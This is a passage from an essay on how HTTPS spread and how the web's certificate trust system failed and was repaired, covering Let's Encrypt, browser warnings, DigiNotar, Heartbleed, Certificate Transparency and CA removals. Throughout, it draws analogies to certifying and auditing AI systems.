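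Hosting companies mattered because they could switch millions of sites to HTTPS without asking the owners to do anything. Around 200 of them had built Let's Encrypt into their services by 2019. One plugin for cPanel, a control panel that many hosts use, accounted for about half of the domains with a Let's Encrypt certificate. The owners of those domains didn't have to decide whether TLS was worth using, and many had probably never heard of it.

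An AI safety standard could copy this for checks that a machine can do, such as confirming a signature or running a fixed set of tests. An audit that takes weeks of expert judgement would stay expensive even with generous sponsors.

### How fast HTTPS spread

The share of the web that uses HTTPS depends a lot on how it is measured. Felt and colleagues give the example of two people who search for "cats" and read the same nine unencrypted results. Alice opens each result in a new tab, so she loads the encrypted search page only once, and 10% of her page loads are HTTPS. Bob goes back to the search page before opening each new result, so 50% of his page loads are HTTPS.

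The choice of metric also changed the measured share of HTTPS in practice. In February 2017, 63% of the pages that American Windows users loaded in Chrome came over HTTPS. Including moves within a page, such as clicking on a friend's name in Facebook, raised the figure to 77%. Counting websites gives a much lower number than either, because a few huge sites get most of the visits and switched early.

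Later figures come from Google's own browser data, which Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), in *HTTPS by default*, summarise, and from EFF (2017).

| Period | What was counted | HTTPS share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Page loads in Chrome | 30–45% | Thompson and colleagues |
| February 2016 to February 2017 | 100 top non-Google sites, HTTPS by default | 24% to 44% | Felt and colleagues |
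| April 2016 to February 2017 | About a million sites, HTTPS available | 30% to 40% | Felt and colleagues |
| April 2016 to February 2017 | The same million, HTTPS by default | 5% to 10% | Felt and colleagues |
| End of 2017 | Web pages | 66% | EFF |
| 2019 | Page loads in Chrome, by platform | 72–95% | Aas and colleagues |
| About 2020 | Page loads in Chrome, by platform | 95–99% | Thompson and colleagues |
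| 2025 | Page loads in Chrome, public sites only | 97% (Linux) to over 99% (Android, Mac) | Thompson and colleagues |

In 2017 Felt and colleagues predicted that desktop browsing would be largely HTTPS within two years, and they were about right. They expected small sites to take five more years unless a tool or hosting service brought a breakthrough.

HTTPS also spread unevenly between countries. In early 2017, only 36% of page loads in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS in Japan, and 29% in South Korea. Japan's most popular sites were less likely than others to support HTTPS, but the difference was far too small to explain the gap, and Felt and colleagues could only guess at the causes. They noted that browser makers couldn't press unencrypted sites as hard as they wanted, because users in some countries would have seen warnings on most pages.

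### Which measure did the work?

Felt and colleagues attribute the growth among top sites to public demand and the features that browsers reserved for HTTPS, and the growth among small sites to Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms. Aas and colleagues also attribute significant growth to Let's Encrypt. Both explanations are plausible, but they come from people who worked on the measures, and neither paper compares sites that faced one measure with similar sites that didn't.

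Such a comparison would be hard to make even now. The ranking signal and the browsers' restrictions applied to every site at once, which leaves no control group. The measures also overlapped in time. Chrome's HTTPS share was already rising in 2014 and 2015, before Let's Encrypt opened, and was still rising when browsers began labeling unencrypted pages in 2017. The measures strengthened each other, too. A warning label puts more pressure on a site owner who can remove it for free, and a hosting company has more reason to automate certificates when its customers complain about the label. If two measures work only in combination, we can't correctly divide the credit between them.

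Free certificates from Let's Encrypt can't explain all of the growth in encryption. Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 sites that stayed among the top million from 2015 to 2019. The number without TLS fell from 62,142 to 20,362, a drop of nearly 42,000. By the end, 30,229 of the sites used Let's Encrypt, and some of those had switched from other certificate authorities. Even if all of them had been new to encryption, other certificate authorities would still have gained more than 11,000 sites. Some of the certificates from other authorities may also have come free with a hosting package.

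Let's Encrypt secured only a small share of most people's browsing. In 2019 it had more valid certificates than all other certificate authorities combined, but it secured only 3.7% of new connections in a test version of Firefox, because the biggest sites bought their certificates elsewhere. Most of the rise in encrypted page loads therefore came from large companies that could always have afforded a certificate, so price is a poor explanation for why they adopted encryption. Let's Encrypt's main achievement was to bring in the small sites, without which browsers could never have treated an unencrypted page as abnormal.

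### What users do with warnings

Browsers had long shown a full-page warning when a site's certificate failed a check. Security engineers widely believed that users ignored these warnings, mostly because of small laboratory studies. In one, 15 of 22 people clicked through without reading the warning. But laboratories distort behaviour, and in a later study more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task.

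*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how people responded to browser warnings in real life, using anonymous usage reports that some Chrome and Firefox users had agreed to send. The reports covered 25.4 million warnings in May and June 2013. Users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's certificate warnings and 33.0% of Firefox's. For warnings about malicious software and fake sites, the rates ranged from 7% to 23%. This suggests that users did respond to warnings, though much more to some than to others.

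The gap between the browsers is hard to interpret. Chrome didn't let users click through warnings on certain important sites, and Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 points. Firefox also remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit, so someone who used the same badly configured site every day would have raised Chrome's rate and barely affected Firefox's. The Firefox figure also comes from only 10,976 warnings, all from people running pre-release versions.

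Many certificate warnings are false alarms caused by an expired certificate or a careless administrator, and the browser usually can't distinguish these from an attack. People who see many false alarms have some reason to stop paying attention to the warnings.

Two years later, in *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tried to write a warning that people would understand. They cut the technical terms and brought the text down to about a sixth-grade reading level. They replaced Chrome's old heading, "The site's security certificate is not trusted!", with "Your connection is not private". They tested their text against four existing browser warnings in short online surveys, which drew 7,537 responses. The questions covered where the threat came from, what data was at risk and how likely a false alarm was. The new text did slightly better on the source of the threat, but comprehension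 was low for every version. The team concluded that they had "ultimately failed" to write a well-understood warning.

The new warning page still got more users to turn back, by showing the safe choice as a bright blue button and hiding the unsafe one behind a link marked "Advanced". In a field experiment, it raised the share of users who turned back by nearly 30 percentage points. After Google released it to everyone in Chrome 37, the share rose from 37% to 62%.

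Users became safer without learning much about the danger, because the browser maker decided what they should do and made it the easy option. This power is useful when the browser maker is right. But it also means a rise in compliance isn't evidence that people agree with a rule or even know what it is.

### From padlock to "Not secure"

Browsers showed full-page warnings for broken encryption, but for most of the web's history they gave no warning for pages without encryption. Instead, they marked encrypted pages with a padlock. Akhawe and Felt cite an eye-tracking study in which none of the 16 participants looked at the lock when asked to browse normally.

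People who noticed the browser's padlock icon often took it as a sign that the site was honest, which a certificate doesn't prove. This misunderstanding helped fraudsters. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites (fake sites that steal passwords) used HTTPS by 2019, many with certificates from Let's Encrypt.

Critics wanted CAs to refuse such sites. Let's Encrypt once checked applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites, but stopped. Aas and colleagues argue that a CA is badly placed to police content, because a site can change completely the day after it gets its certificate. They also consider the CA's only sanction far too blunt, since it would have to cut off an entire news site over one advert that carried malware. They would leave the job to browsers and search engines, which can check individual pages continually. An AI audit can go out of date in the same way once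 a customer connects the model to new tools.

Browser makers gradually shifted from highlighting encrypted pages to highlighting unencrypted ones. Felt, Reeder and colleagues (2016), in *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, surveyed 1,329 people about Chrome's existing symbols. They tested 40 icons and seven short phrases on thousands more, and chose three indicators that Chrome adopted. In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began to warn users who were about to type a password or card number into an unencrypted page. From July 2018 Chrome labelled every unencrypted page "Not secure".

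In September 2023, Google replaced the padlock in Chrome's address bar with a neutral settings icon. Google's research two years earlier had found that only 11% of participants correctly understood what the padlock meant. By then nearly every page had one, so users could no longer use it to distinguish honest sites from dishonest ones.

### Chrome asks before it connects

After about 2020 the growth of HTTPS stalled. In October 2025 Thompson and colleagues announced that, starting a year later, Chrome would ask users for permission before opening any public site without HTTPS. They argued that the last few per cent of connections still mattered because an attacker needs only one unencrypted page to redirect a victim. Many of the remaining unencrypted connections were old redirects to secure sites, which happened too quickly for users to see a warning label.

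On 21 October 2026, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that the warning was on by default for all users, as scheduled. They had turned it on earlier in the year for people who had chosen Chrome's stricter protection mode. They objected to the old "Not secure" label mainly because it appeared only after the browser had connected, when the user's data might already have been exposed.

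Google designed the warnings to be rare. Chrome doesn't repeat the warning for a site the user visits regularly, and it exempts private addresses such as those of home routers, for which no CA can issue a normal certificate. These addresses were the largest source of unencrypted traffic. In a trial before the announcement, the median user got less than one warning a week. Warnings were even rarer in early data from the full release, with nearly 95% of desktop users seeing none in a given week and fewer than 1% seeing three or more, according to *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026).

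Google also contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits. Thompson and colleagues found that for many of them the switch wasn't especially hard and had "simply not received attention". Inattention is a modest but common reason for not adopting a standard, and a deadline helps with it where a subsidy or a better design does little.

HTTPS is still not compulsory, but unencrypted websites have become inconvenient to visit. Users can click past the browser's warning or turn it off. Google says Chrome is the first browser to have the warning on by default.

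### Why browsers could do this

Four companies, Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, make nearly all the browsers that people use, so a site owner who dislikes their rules has no real alternative. The browsers also update themselves. Akhawe and Felt note that by 2013 Chrome and Firefox were automatically installing new versions every six or seven weeks. A new rule could therefore reach most users within months, without each of them having to choose to update. In the 1990s and 2000s, old browsers had held back improvements to TLS for years.

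The warning also penalized the site's owner, who could make it go away. But warnings work only while they are unusual. Even in 2015, blocking unencrypted pages would have kept Chrome's users from more than half of what they wanted to read, and many would have switched to another browser. Google therefore had to increase its pressure on websites gradually.

That is why the order mattered. Free, automatic certificates came in 2015, warnings on password pages in 2017, the general label in 2018 and the permission request in 2026. At each stage the browser makers penalised fewer sites, and those sites had less excuse for not encrypting. Any party that wanted to play the same role for AI would probably need to have a cheap control available before it started refusing anyone.

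With all this in place, browser makers can now move quickly. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting CA keys of a widely used type, P-256, as part of a faster move to stronger cryptography. Sites that depend on such a key have just over three months to replace their certificates, or their visitors will see a full-page warning. Ten years earlier, when many administrators still bought and installed each certificate by hand, such a deadline would have broken much of the encrypted web.

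## 2011 to 2014: Forged certificates expose the trust system

HTTPS protects users only if the browser can tell a real website from an impostor, and in 2011 attackers defeated that check. Browsers let any CA in their root store vouch for any website. Even if a bank chose its CA carefully, browsers would accept a certificate in the bank's name from any other CA in the store. An attacker could therefore impersonate the bank by breaking into whichever CA had the worst security. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, put the number of CAs that browsers trusted at about 600 and concluded that HTTPS was only as secure as the weakest of them.

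### How small risks add up

Suppose a browser trusts 150 CAs, and each has a 0.1% chance of a break-in in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that all 150 get through the year safely is 0.999^150, or about 0.86. So the chance that at least one is broken into is about 14% a year, and about 78% over ten years. With 600 CAs, it would be 45% in a single year.

One careless CA can undermine the security the others provide. If one of the 150 has a 10% chance of a break-in each year and the rest stay at 0.1%, the yearly chance of at least one break-in rises from 14% to 22%, and every website is exposed to that risk.

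The 0.1% is only an illustration, and the number of CAs is also debatable, since one company may run dozens. In September 2011 Mozilla wrote to just 54 CAs that had root certificates in its software, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. With 54 independent CAs, the yearly risk would be about 5%. Independence is doubtful too, because an attacker who has learned how to break into one CA may well try another. If break-ins cluster, there will be more years with none than the formula predicts, and more years with several break-ins.

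In March 2011 an attacker broke into two Italian partners of Comodo, one of the largest CAs, and obtained nine certificates for Google, Microsoft, Skype, Yahoo and others. The partners were "registration authorities", which handle applications on a CA's behalf, so the attacker could get certificates without taking over Comodo's own signing servers. ENISA pointed out that large CAs worked with hundreds of resellers, each of which gave attackers another way in.

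### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration of Dutch notaries. It sold certificates for websites, for signatures with the same legal force as handwritten ones, and for the Dutch government's own services. The security company Fox-IT investigated the break-in at DigiNotar and reported its first findings within a week in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011). *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) gave the full account a year later.

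On 17 June 2011 an intruder took over DigiNotar's public web servers, which ran outdated software. The intruder then moved into the office network and, on 1 July, into the part of the network that held the CA servers. DigiNotar kept those servers in a highly secured room, with no direct connection to the internet. But the intruder built tunnels through machines they already controlled, and could then operate the CA servers as if sitting at the screen. All of these servers belonged to one Windows domain, so one username and password gave access to all of them. Prins found the password easy to crack and found no antivirus software on the servers he examined.

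DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a separate hardware device, and staff had to activate each key with a smartcard. Even an intruder with full control of a server couldn't sign anything while the key was inactive. However, some servers had been automatically producing signed lists of cancelled certificates, which required an active key. DigiNotar couldn't give the investigators records of when staff had activated the keys. It seems likely that some keys stayed active, which would have let the servers sign the lists automatically and the intruder sign certificates.

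The intruder first tried to sign a certificate on 2 July and succeeded on 10 July. Fox-IT eventually identified 531 forged certificates. The list that Prins published includes 26 for Google's domains as a group, 25 for the CIA's website and others for Facebook, Skype, Mossad and Windows Update. On one of the CA servers, the intruder had left a Persian phrase that had also turned up after the attack on Comodo.

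### Six weeks of silence

DigiNotar had an automatic test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records, but the test had stopped working. When staff repaired it on 19 July, it immediately showed a mismatch. They cancelled 128 forged certificates that day, 129 more within two days and another 75 on 27 July.

Also on 27 July, the security company ITsec delivered a report on the incident. According to Prins, ITsec found two compromised CA servers, but Fox-IT later found that the intruder had taken over all eight. By the end of July, DigiNotar believed it had contained the problem. It told neither its customers nor the government, although Prins writes that by 28 July it had found evidence that someone was using forged certificates in Iran.

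One of the forged certificates that DigiNotar had missed covered all of Google's subdomains, including Gmail. DigiNotar couldn't have found it by checking its records, because its serial number wasn't in them. From 4 August, an attacker used the certificate on a large scale to impersonate Google to people in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attacker most likely planted forged answers in Iranian DNS servers, a kind of forgery that DNSSEC's signatures are meant to prevent. Users who typed Google's address then reached the attacker's server, and their browsers accepted its certificate.

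The investigators estimated the number of victims using OCSP, a feature that lets a browser check whether a CA has cancelled a certificate. The browsers of people under attack sent OCSP queries to DigiNotar, whose server logged them. Queries about the forged Google certificate came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Most of the rest seem to have been proxies and similar services that hide a user's location. Hoogstraaten and colleagues call this count a very rough approximation of the number of people, since a household or office can share an address, one person can use several, and some old browsers didn't send queries.

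DigiNotar's own server was recording the attack while it happened. But OCSP gave the victims little protection, because under the standard a server normally answered "good" for any certificate it had no record of the CA cancelling, even one the CA had no record of issuing. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed its server to reject every certificate that wasn't on a list of known genuine ones.

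The attacker could have read victims' emails and stolen the cookies that kept them logged in to Google. Prins warns that someone with access to a person's email can also reset their passwords on other sites, such as Facebook and Twitter. The interception appears to have targeted Iranians' private communications, and a Dutch member of parliament said DigiNotar's silence had put lives at risk.

The forgery came to light because Google had built an extra check into Chrome, called pinning, that limited which certificates the browser accepted for Google's own sites. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google support forum that Chrome had blocked the site. Germany's computer emergency team told its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar on 29 August, and DigiNotar cancelled the certificate that evening. The check covered Google's sites because Google made the browser. Most other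 websites had no such protection, so a forged certificate for one of them might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Removing a CA that a government relied on

Browser makers couldn't block every forged certificate, because nobody had a complete list. DigiNotar had stored its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering. The CA software might also have been able to produce forgeries with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine certificates. The only safe response was to stop trusting DigiNotar altogether, and most browser makers had done so by early September.

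DigiNotar's parent company, VASCO, said on 30 August that it expected little effect on the web certificate business, but DigiNotar went bankrupt three weeks later.

Removal also harmed organisations that had done nothing wrong. SCL's *The DigiNotar Case* explains that Dutch public bodies used DigiNotar's certificates for tax assessments and for DigiD, the system citizens use to log in to government services, and that notaries and bailiffs used them for land register entries. Ministers at first thought the break-in affected only the certificates DigiNotar sold under its own brand. On 2 September Fox-IT told officials that it couldn't rule out forgeries of the government certificates. That night the interior minister held an emergency press conference, the start of what *DigiNotar* (van der Meulen, 2013) calls the country's first digital disaster.

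The state took over DigiNotar's operations the same night, partly to stop the certificates from disappearing all at once, since many of them connected computer systems with no person there to click past a warning. Two ministers explained in a letter to parliament, published as Tweede Kamer's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011), that the government was replacing the certificates in stages. It had also asked Microsoft to delay the Dutch release of a software update that would have ended trust in DigiNotar, and it promised leniency to taxpayers who missed deadlines because of the incident. Microsoft held the update back for a week, which left Dutch users exposed to any remaining forgeries for longer.

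The disruption was smaller than some of the news coverage suggested. IEEE Spectrum repeats a press report that the government had told its 17 million citizens to go back to pen and paper. The ministers' letter, written during the crisis, said that payments, railways and Schiphol airport were unaffected. A follow-up letter in the records of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, says that a few municipalities had problems with online services and that the bar association decided to exchange documents with the courts on paper. But the national crisis organisation had to work for nearly two weeks to keep the damage that small.

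Although DigiNotar was a small CA, removing it required a national emergency response, and some customers fought the removal. Professional bodies for notaries and bailiffs went to court to keep their signature certificates valid until they had new ones, and lost on 27 September. The tax administration got an exception when DigiNotar's remaining public certificates were cancelled in November. The certificates used for tax returns stayed valid because officials had added other safeguards and accepted the remaining risk.

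### The audits DigiNotar passed

DigiNotar had a good audit record. In December 2008 its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (2008), reported on it under WebTrust, an audit standard for CAs. The report cautioned that errors or fraud might still go undetected. In November 2010 PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that DigiNotar's management system met two European standards, one for legally binding signatures and one that included the more demanding "extended validation" web certificates. That certificate was to run for three years, with annual checks. The last audit report dates from March 2011, three months before the break-in.

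An auditor had approved this network under the Dutch audit scheme, which IJzinga and Vlug (2012) examined for the government in *Evaluatie PKI*. They found weaknesses in the supervision, the standards and the audits themselves, rather than a single point of failure. Auditors were accredited to assess management systems, meaning a company's procedures and responsibilities, not its computers. They looked at samples of the technology, but the scheme didn't clearly require this, and the standards were vague about information security. An auditor could therefore confirm that a CA had a process for managing passwords without trying to crack any of the passwords.

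Failures also had few consequences. Auditors recorded departures from the standard, but in practice no CA lost its certificate over them, and one important component took several years to be configured properly. The auditors worked for the CAs under contracts that kept their findings confidential. The public saw only a short statement of conformity and couldn't tell from it what kind of assurance it gave.

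IJzinga and Vlug studied the scheme as a whole, so their report doesn't show what PricewaterhouseCoopers did at DigiNotar, but it makes the result less surprising. Dirkx (2012), in *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, a report by the government's internal audit service, adds that a full audit took place only every three years and that auditors never came unannounced. The public bodies meant to oversee the scheme relied heavily on the auditor. The telecoms regulator, OPTA, normally asked for each year's report around August, so when the scandal broke it hadn't yet requested the one from March.

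OPTA supervised the certificates for legally binding signatures, and a ministry oversaw those for government services. But the forged certificates were ordinary web certificates, over which the state had no control except as a customer. Browser makers were responsible for policing those.

OPTA ended DigiNotar's registration on 14 September. The bankruptcy trustee objected, arguing that no audit had ever criticised the use of one Windows domain for all the CA servers. OPTA replied in its *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012) that an auditor's failure to criticise a security measure doesn't show that it meets the standard. It added that the lack of antivirus software and central logging would have violated the rules even without a break-in. The Rechtbank Rotterdam (2013) upheld the decision.

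OPTA was surely right, but its answer is awkward for anyone who relies on audits. Dutch rules presumed that a CA with a valid certificate of conformity met the legal requirements. OPTA dropped that presumption for DigiNotar only after the attacker had exposed weaknesses in the network that the audits had not.

### A market that doesn't reward security

If customers could have recognised a careless CA, they might have left it before anyone broke in. Asghari, van Eeten and colleagues (2014), in *Security Collapse in the HTTPS Market*, studied why this didn't happen, and compared the business of CAs to the financial sector before its own crisis. A summary in CircleID's *A Look at the Security Collapse in the HTTPS Market* (2014) lists four problems:

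- An attacker can choose the weakest of hundreds of CAs.
- CAs can conceal security incidents, so buyers can't judge their quality.
- Customers and users bear the damage when a CA fails.
- Browsers can't withdraw trust from the largest CAs, which are "too big to fail".

A website owner gains little from a careful CA even when it is easy to identify. In the earlier example with 150 CAs, suppose a website switches to one that has cut its risk from 0.1% to 0.01%. The chance that some CA fails and lets an attacker impersonate the site falls only from 13.94% to 13.86%. That small benefit goes to every website, whether or not it buys from the careful CA. Google wasn't relying on DigiNotar to secure Gmail, and neither Google nor its Iranian users could have protected themselves by choosing a different CA.

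Websites pay a certificate authority (CA) to certify them, but the visitors who rely on its checks pay it nothing. Websites want certificates quickly and with little effort, so a CA that asks more questions than its competitors annoys its customers, while the extra checks mostly protect people who aren't its customers.

*Security Economics in the HTTPS Value Chain*, a related paper, found that a few CAs dominated the market, prices differed widely and companies competed little on price. One might instead expect every CA in such a market to cut its prices and security to the minimum, because technically a browser treats a cheap ordinary certificate much like an expensive one. One plausible explanation is that buying from a well-known CA lowers the risk that a site's certificate will stop being trusted. Browser makers will hesitate to remove a CA that serves a large part of the web, so its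 customers' sites are less likely to suddenly show visitors a warning page. In that case, a CA's size protects it from punishment, which attracts more customers.

After the two break-ins of 2011, browsers went on trusting Comodo but stopped trusting DigiNotar within weeks. Size may have protected Comodo, which had roughly a quarter of the market. ENISA thought that a CA that large might be too large to fail. But Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog, judged DigiNotar's break-in to be far worse, because the intruder had reached all its core servers, while Comodo's was more contained. DigiNotar had also kept quiet about the break-in and couldn't say which certificates it had signed. A browser maker that ignored market share might therefore still have kept Comodo and removed DigiNotar.

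Asghari and colleagues expected the EU's proposed law to reinforce the weaknesses, found that hardly anyone had adopted the technical fixes, and predicted that the problems would last for years. Browser makers later removed some much larger CAs, so the claim that size protects a CA was too strong, at least in the long run.

### Heartbleed and the risk of shared code

The system failed in a very different way in April 2014, when a bug called Heartbleed was disclosed. The bug was in OpenSSL, a free code library that many web servers used to run TLS. It came from a programmer's mistake in one optional feature, not from the CAs or the design of TLS, and everyone who installed the affected versions got it.

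The feature, called heartbeat, lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short piece of data and states its length, and the second sends the same data back. The faulty code didn't compare the stated length with the real one. If an attacker sent five letters and gave the length as 60,000, the server returned the five letters followed by almost 60,000 characters of whatever was next to them in its memory. That could include passwords, login cookies or the private key that proved the site's identity. The attacker could repeat this as often as they liked, and ordinary server logs didn't show it.

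Installing the corrected code took minutes, but attackers might already have stolen an affected site's private key. Careful administrators therefore also had to create a new key, get a new certificate and cancel the old one, which most of them did by hand at the time.

The bug had been in released versions of OpenSSL for about two years. Some of the richest companies in the world depended on the library, but its few maintainers were mostly volunteers and had very little money. Companies could use the code without paying for its upkeep, so most didn't pay. This resembles the bootstrapping problem that held back HTTPS in its early years, except that everyone had already adopted the technology and nobody felt responsible for maintaining it.

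CircleID's list of the incidents that exposed HTTPS also includes "gotofail", a bug in Apple's software from the same year as the OpenSSL flaw. One accidentally repeated line of code made devices skip a check of the server's signature.

Heartbleed calls for almost the opposite remedy to DigiNotar. Trusting fewer CAs is safer because each one adds risk to the whole web, but relying on a single code library means that one bug can expose a large part of the web at once. If servers had been split among four equally buggy libraries, about as many would have been exposed on average over the years, but rarely all on the same day. However, four libraries would have needed four teams of maintainers, and in 2014 there was barely enough support for one.

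### What an AI trust layer would inherit

A shared system of safety certificates for AI would also be vulnerable to its weakest certifier, and the problem could be worse than on the web. DigiNotar's intruder had to break in to get false certificates, whereas a developer with an unsafe model could legally hire the most lenient auditor on the approved list. Restricting each auditor to the kinds of systems it understands would limit the damage. Browsers in 2011 generally didn't restrict CAs in a similar way.

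The developer would probably also pay for the audit. DigiNotar shows the risk at two levels, because websites paid the CA and the CA hired its auditors. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, with a regulator or industry body assigning the auditor. The auditor would then have less reason to please the company it examines, though it might still want to please whoever assigns the work.

Auditors and developers will also have reasons to hide a breach, such as the theft of the key an auditor uses to sign its certificates. A legal duty to report helps only with breaches that a company has noticed. DigiNotar hadn't found the forged Google certificate. Chrome detected it because the browser had independent information about what a genuine one should look like. Browser makers later built a general version of this check, called Certificate Transparency, which relies on public logs of certificates.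 An AI customer who receives a signed statement that a model passed its tests has no such independent information. A public log could show that the auditor had issued the statement, but not that the model had passed.

The last of these risks comes from shared code. If most auditors ran their tests with the same software, one bug in it could invalidate hundreds of certificates at once. As with Heartbleed, fixing the software would be easier than the work that followed, because auditors would have to retest every affected model. Someone would also have to pay to maintain the software in years when nothing seemed wrong with it.

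## 2013 to 2026: Browsers repair and police the trust system

Chrome detected the forged Google certificate of 2011 by checking it against built-in information about Google's real certificates. Google couldn't build in such information for every website, so three of its engineers, Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper, proposed that CAs publish the certificates they sign. Website owners could then search for forged certificates for their own sites. The engineers published their design, Certificate Transparency, in June 2013.

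### A public log of certificates

The certificates go into logs, which are public databases that anyone can read and whose operators can add entries but not change or delete them. Google, Cloudflare, Let's Encrypt and some other CAs run logs. A new certificate normally goes through these steps:

1. The CA checks the applicant, drafts the certificate and sends the draft to at least two logs.
2. Each log returns a signed and dated promise to add the entry within a fixed time, traditionally 24 hours.
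3. The CA puts these promises inside the final certificate and signs it.
4. During the TLS handshake, the browser checks the promises as well as the CA's signature. If there are too few promises from logs it recognises, it refuses the connection.
5. Monitors, which are programs that read every new entry, alert website owners to certificates in their names.

Chrome has applied the rule to all certificates issued since the end of April 2018. Apple followed that October, but Firefox did not until February 2025.

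The design also guards against dishonest log operators. An operator computes a 32-byte hash of each certificate, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until one hash remains. The operator signs and publishes this final hash. Changing one character in an old certificate would change it.

Suppose a log holds eight certificates, A to H, and someone wants proof that C is among them. The operator sends three hashes, for D, the pair AB and the group EFGH. The checker hashes C, combines the result with D's hash to get the hash for CD, combines that with AB's to get ABCD's, and combines that with EFGH's. If the final hash matches the signed top hash, C is in the log. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. A billion is slightly less than 2^30, so a log with a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains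 all of yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order.

A log can fail these checks even when its operator is honest. In 2021 a single bit flipped in one of DigiCert's logs, possibly because of a cosmic ray. The log's contents no longer matched the top hash that DigiCert had signed, and DigiCert could not repair the mismatch, so the log had to stop taking new certificates.

Browsers usually don't check the proofs, because asking a log about a particular certificate would show the log's operator which site the user was visiting. They normally accept the signed promises instead, and Chrome checks a small sample of them afterwards. An attacker could still get an unlogged forgery past Chrome, but would need the signing keys of two logs as well as control of a CA.

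### Someone has to read the log

Certificate Transparency detects misissuance (a CA signing a certificate it shouldn't have) but doesn't prevent it. A log accepts forged certificates as well as real ones, because its operator doesn't know who is entitled to a certificate for a particular bank. The forgery works until someone notices it and gets it cancelled.

Improperly issued certificates can go unnoticed in the public logs for a long time. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian CA called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had made them for internal testing. They were in the logs for up to 18 months before outsiders reported them in September 2025. Cloudflare runs a certificate-monitoring service and one of the logs, but its own alerts failed to flag them, partly because the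 certificates covered a numeric address instead of a domain name.

Chrome, Firefox and Safari users were never at risk, since Microsoft was the only one of the four big root-store owners that trusted Fina. Still, the episode suggests that publication alone is not enough, so whoever sets up a public log of AI incidents or audits should probably budget for people to read it.

### Removing WoSign and Symantec

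Browser makers had removed DigiNotar after a break-in. In the following years they also removed CAs with no known break-ins, because they no longer trusted those companies to follow the rules.

WoSign, a Chinese CA, was an easy case. CAs had agreed to stop signing certificates with SHA-1, an ageing hash function, from 1 January 2016. In 2016 Mozilla found that WoSign had issued some after that date and backdated them. WoSign had also issued a certificate for the main domain of GitHub, a code-sharing site, to a man who controlled only his own page there. It had also quietly bought StartCom, the CA known for its free certificates. Apple, Google and Mozilla stopped accepting new certificates from both companies that autumn.

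Symantec was a much harder case, because in early 2015 it had issued over 30% of all valid certificates. That September its subsidiary Thawte signed a test certificate for google.com without Google's permission, and Google found it in the logs. Symantec investigated and reported 23 improper test certificates. Google then found more in the logs within minutes, and Symantec raised its count to more than 2,600, mostly for unregistered domains.

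In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer found another batch of improper Symantec certificates in the logs. Symantec had let outside partners check applicants, the same arrangement that had let an attacker into Comodo's system in 2011. Symantec counted 127 improper certificates and called Google's account exaggerated. Google counted at least 30,000, because it included every certificate that depended on partners whose work Symantec hadn't properly supervised. Symantec's figure is the better estimate of the errors people had found, but Google's matters more to a browser maker, since nobody could say which of the 30,000 were sound.

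Under Google's final plan, Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's certificates in stages, rejecting the older ones from April 2018 and the rest from October 2018. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake in DigiCert, which offered customers replacement certificates. Mozilla had planned to finish at about the same time as Google but postponed the last step because more than 1% of the top million sites still hadn't replaced their Symantec certificates.

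So browsers could remove a very large CA, despite the fears of Asghari and colleagues, but it took more than a year and a half from Google's first proposal. Because Symantec was so large, it got more time and a good price for the business.

Browsers could remove Symantec largely because certificates are interchangeable. A website that swaps a Symantec certificate for one from DigiCert works exactly as before. AI auditors might be replaceable in this way if others could redo their work at a tolerable cost. A frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models) is much harder to replace, because its customers have built products around one model's abilities. If a cloud company refused to host that model, customers would lose something no competitor sells in identical form.

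### Entrust and the smaller removals

Browser makers have since become stricter. In March 2024 Entrust, a CA with many large corporate customers, turned out to have issued more than 26,000 certificates that lacked a required link to its policy. The mistake was harmless to visitors, but the rules required Entrust to cancel the certificates within five days, and it argued and delayed. Google found that this fitted a pattern of Entrust promising improvements over several years and not delivering them. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would reject Entrust's new certificates from that autumn, and Mozilla and Apple made similar decisions. Entrust sold its certificate business to another CA, Sectigo, the next year.

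Chrome dated Entrust's certificates by their earliest signed timestamp from a log, because WoSign had shown that a CA can backdate its own certificates. A CA can't backdate a timestamp that someone else signs. Existing certificates kept working until they expired, so careful customers had months to move. Google used the same method in 2025 against Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and Netlock in Hungary. Chrome rejects their certificates if the earliest log timestamp is after 31 July 2025.

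It is debatable whether a missing link justified this. A browser maker can't watch a CA check its applicants, so it has to judge the CA by what it can see, such as how the company handles small, public mistakes. That seems a reasonable substitute, given how badly DigiNotar's formal audits had failed. But it also gives browser makers a lot of discretion over other companies' businesses, with no court or regulator involved.

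### How the rules get made

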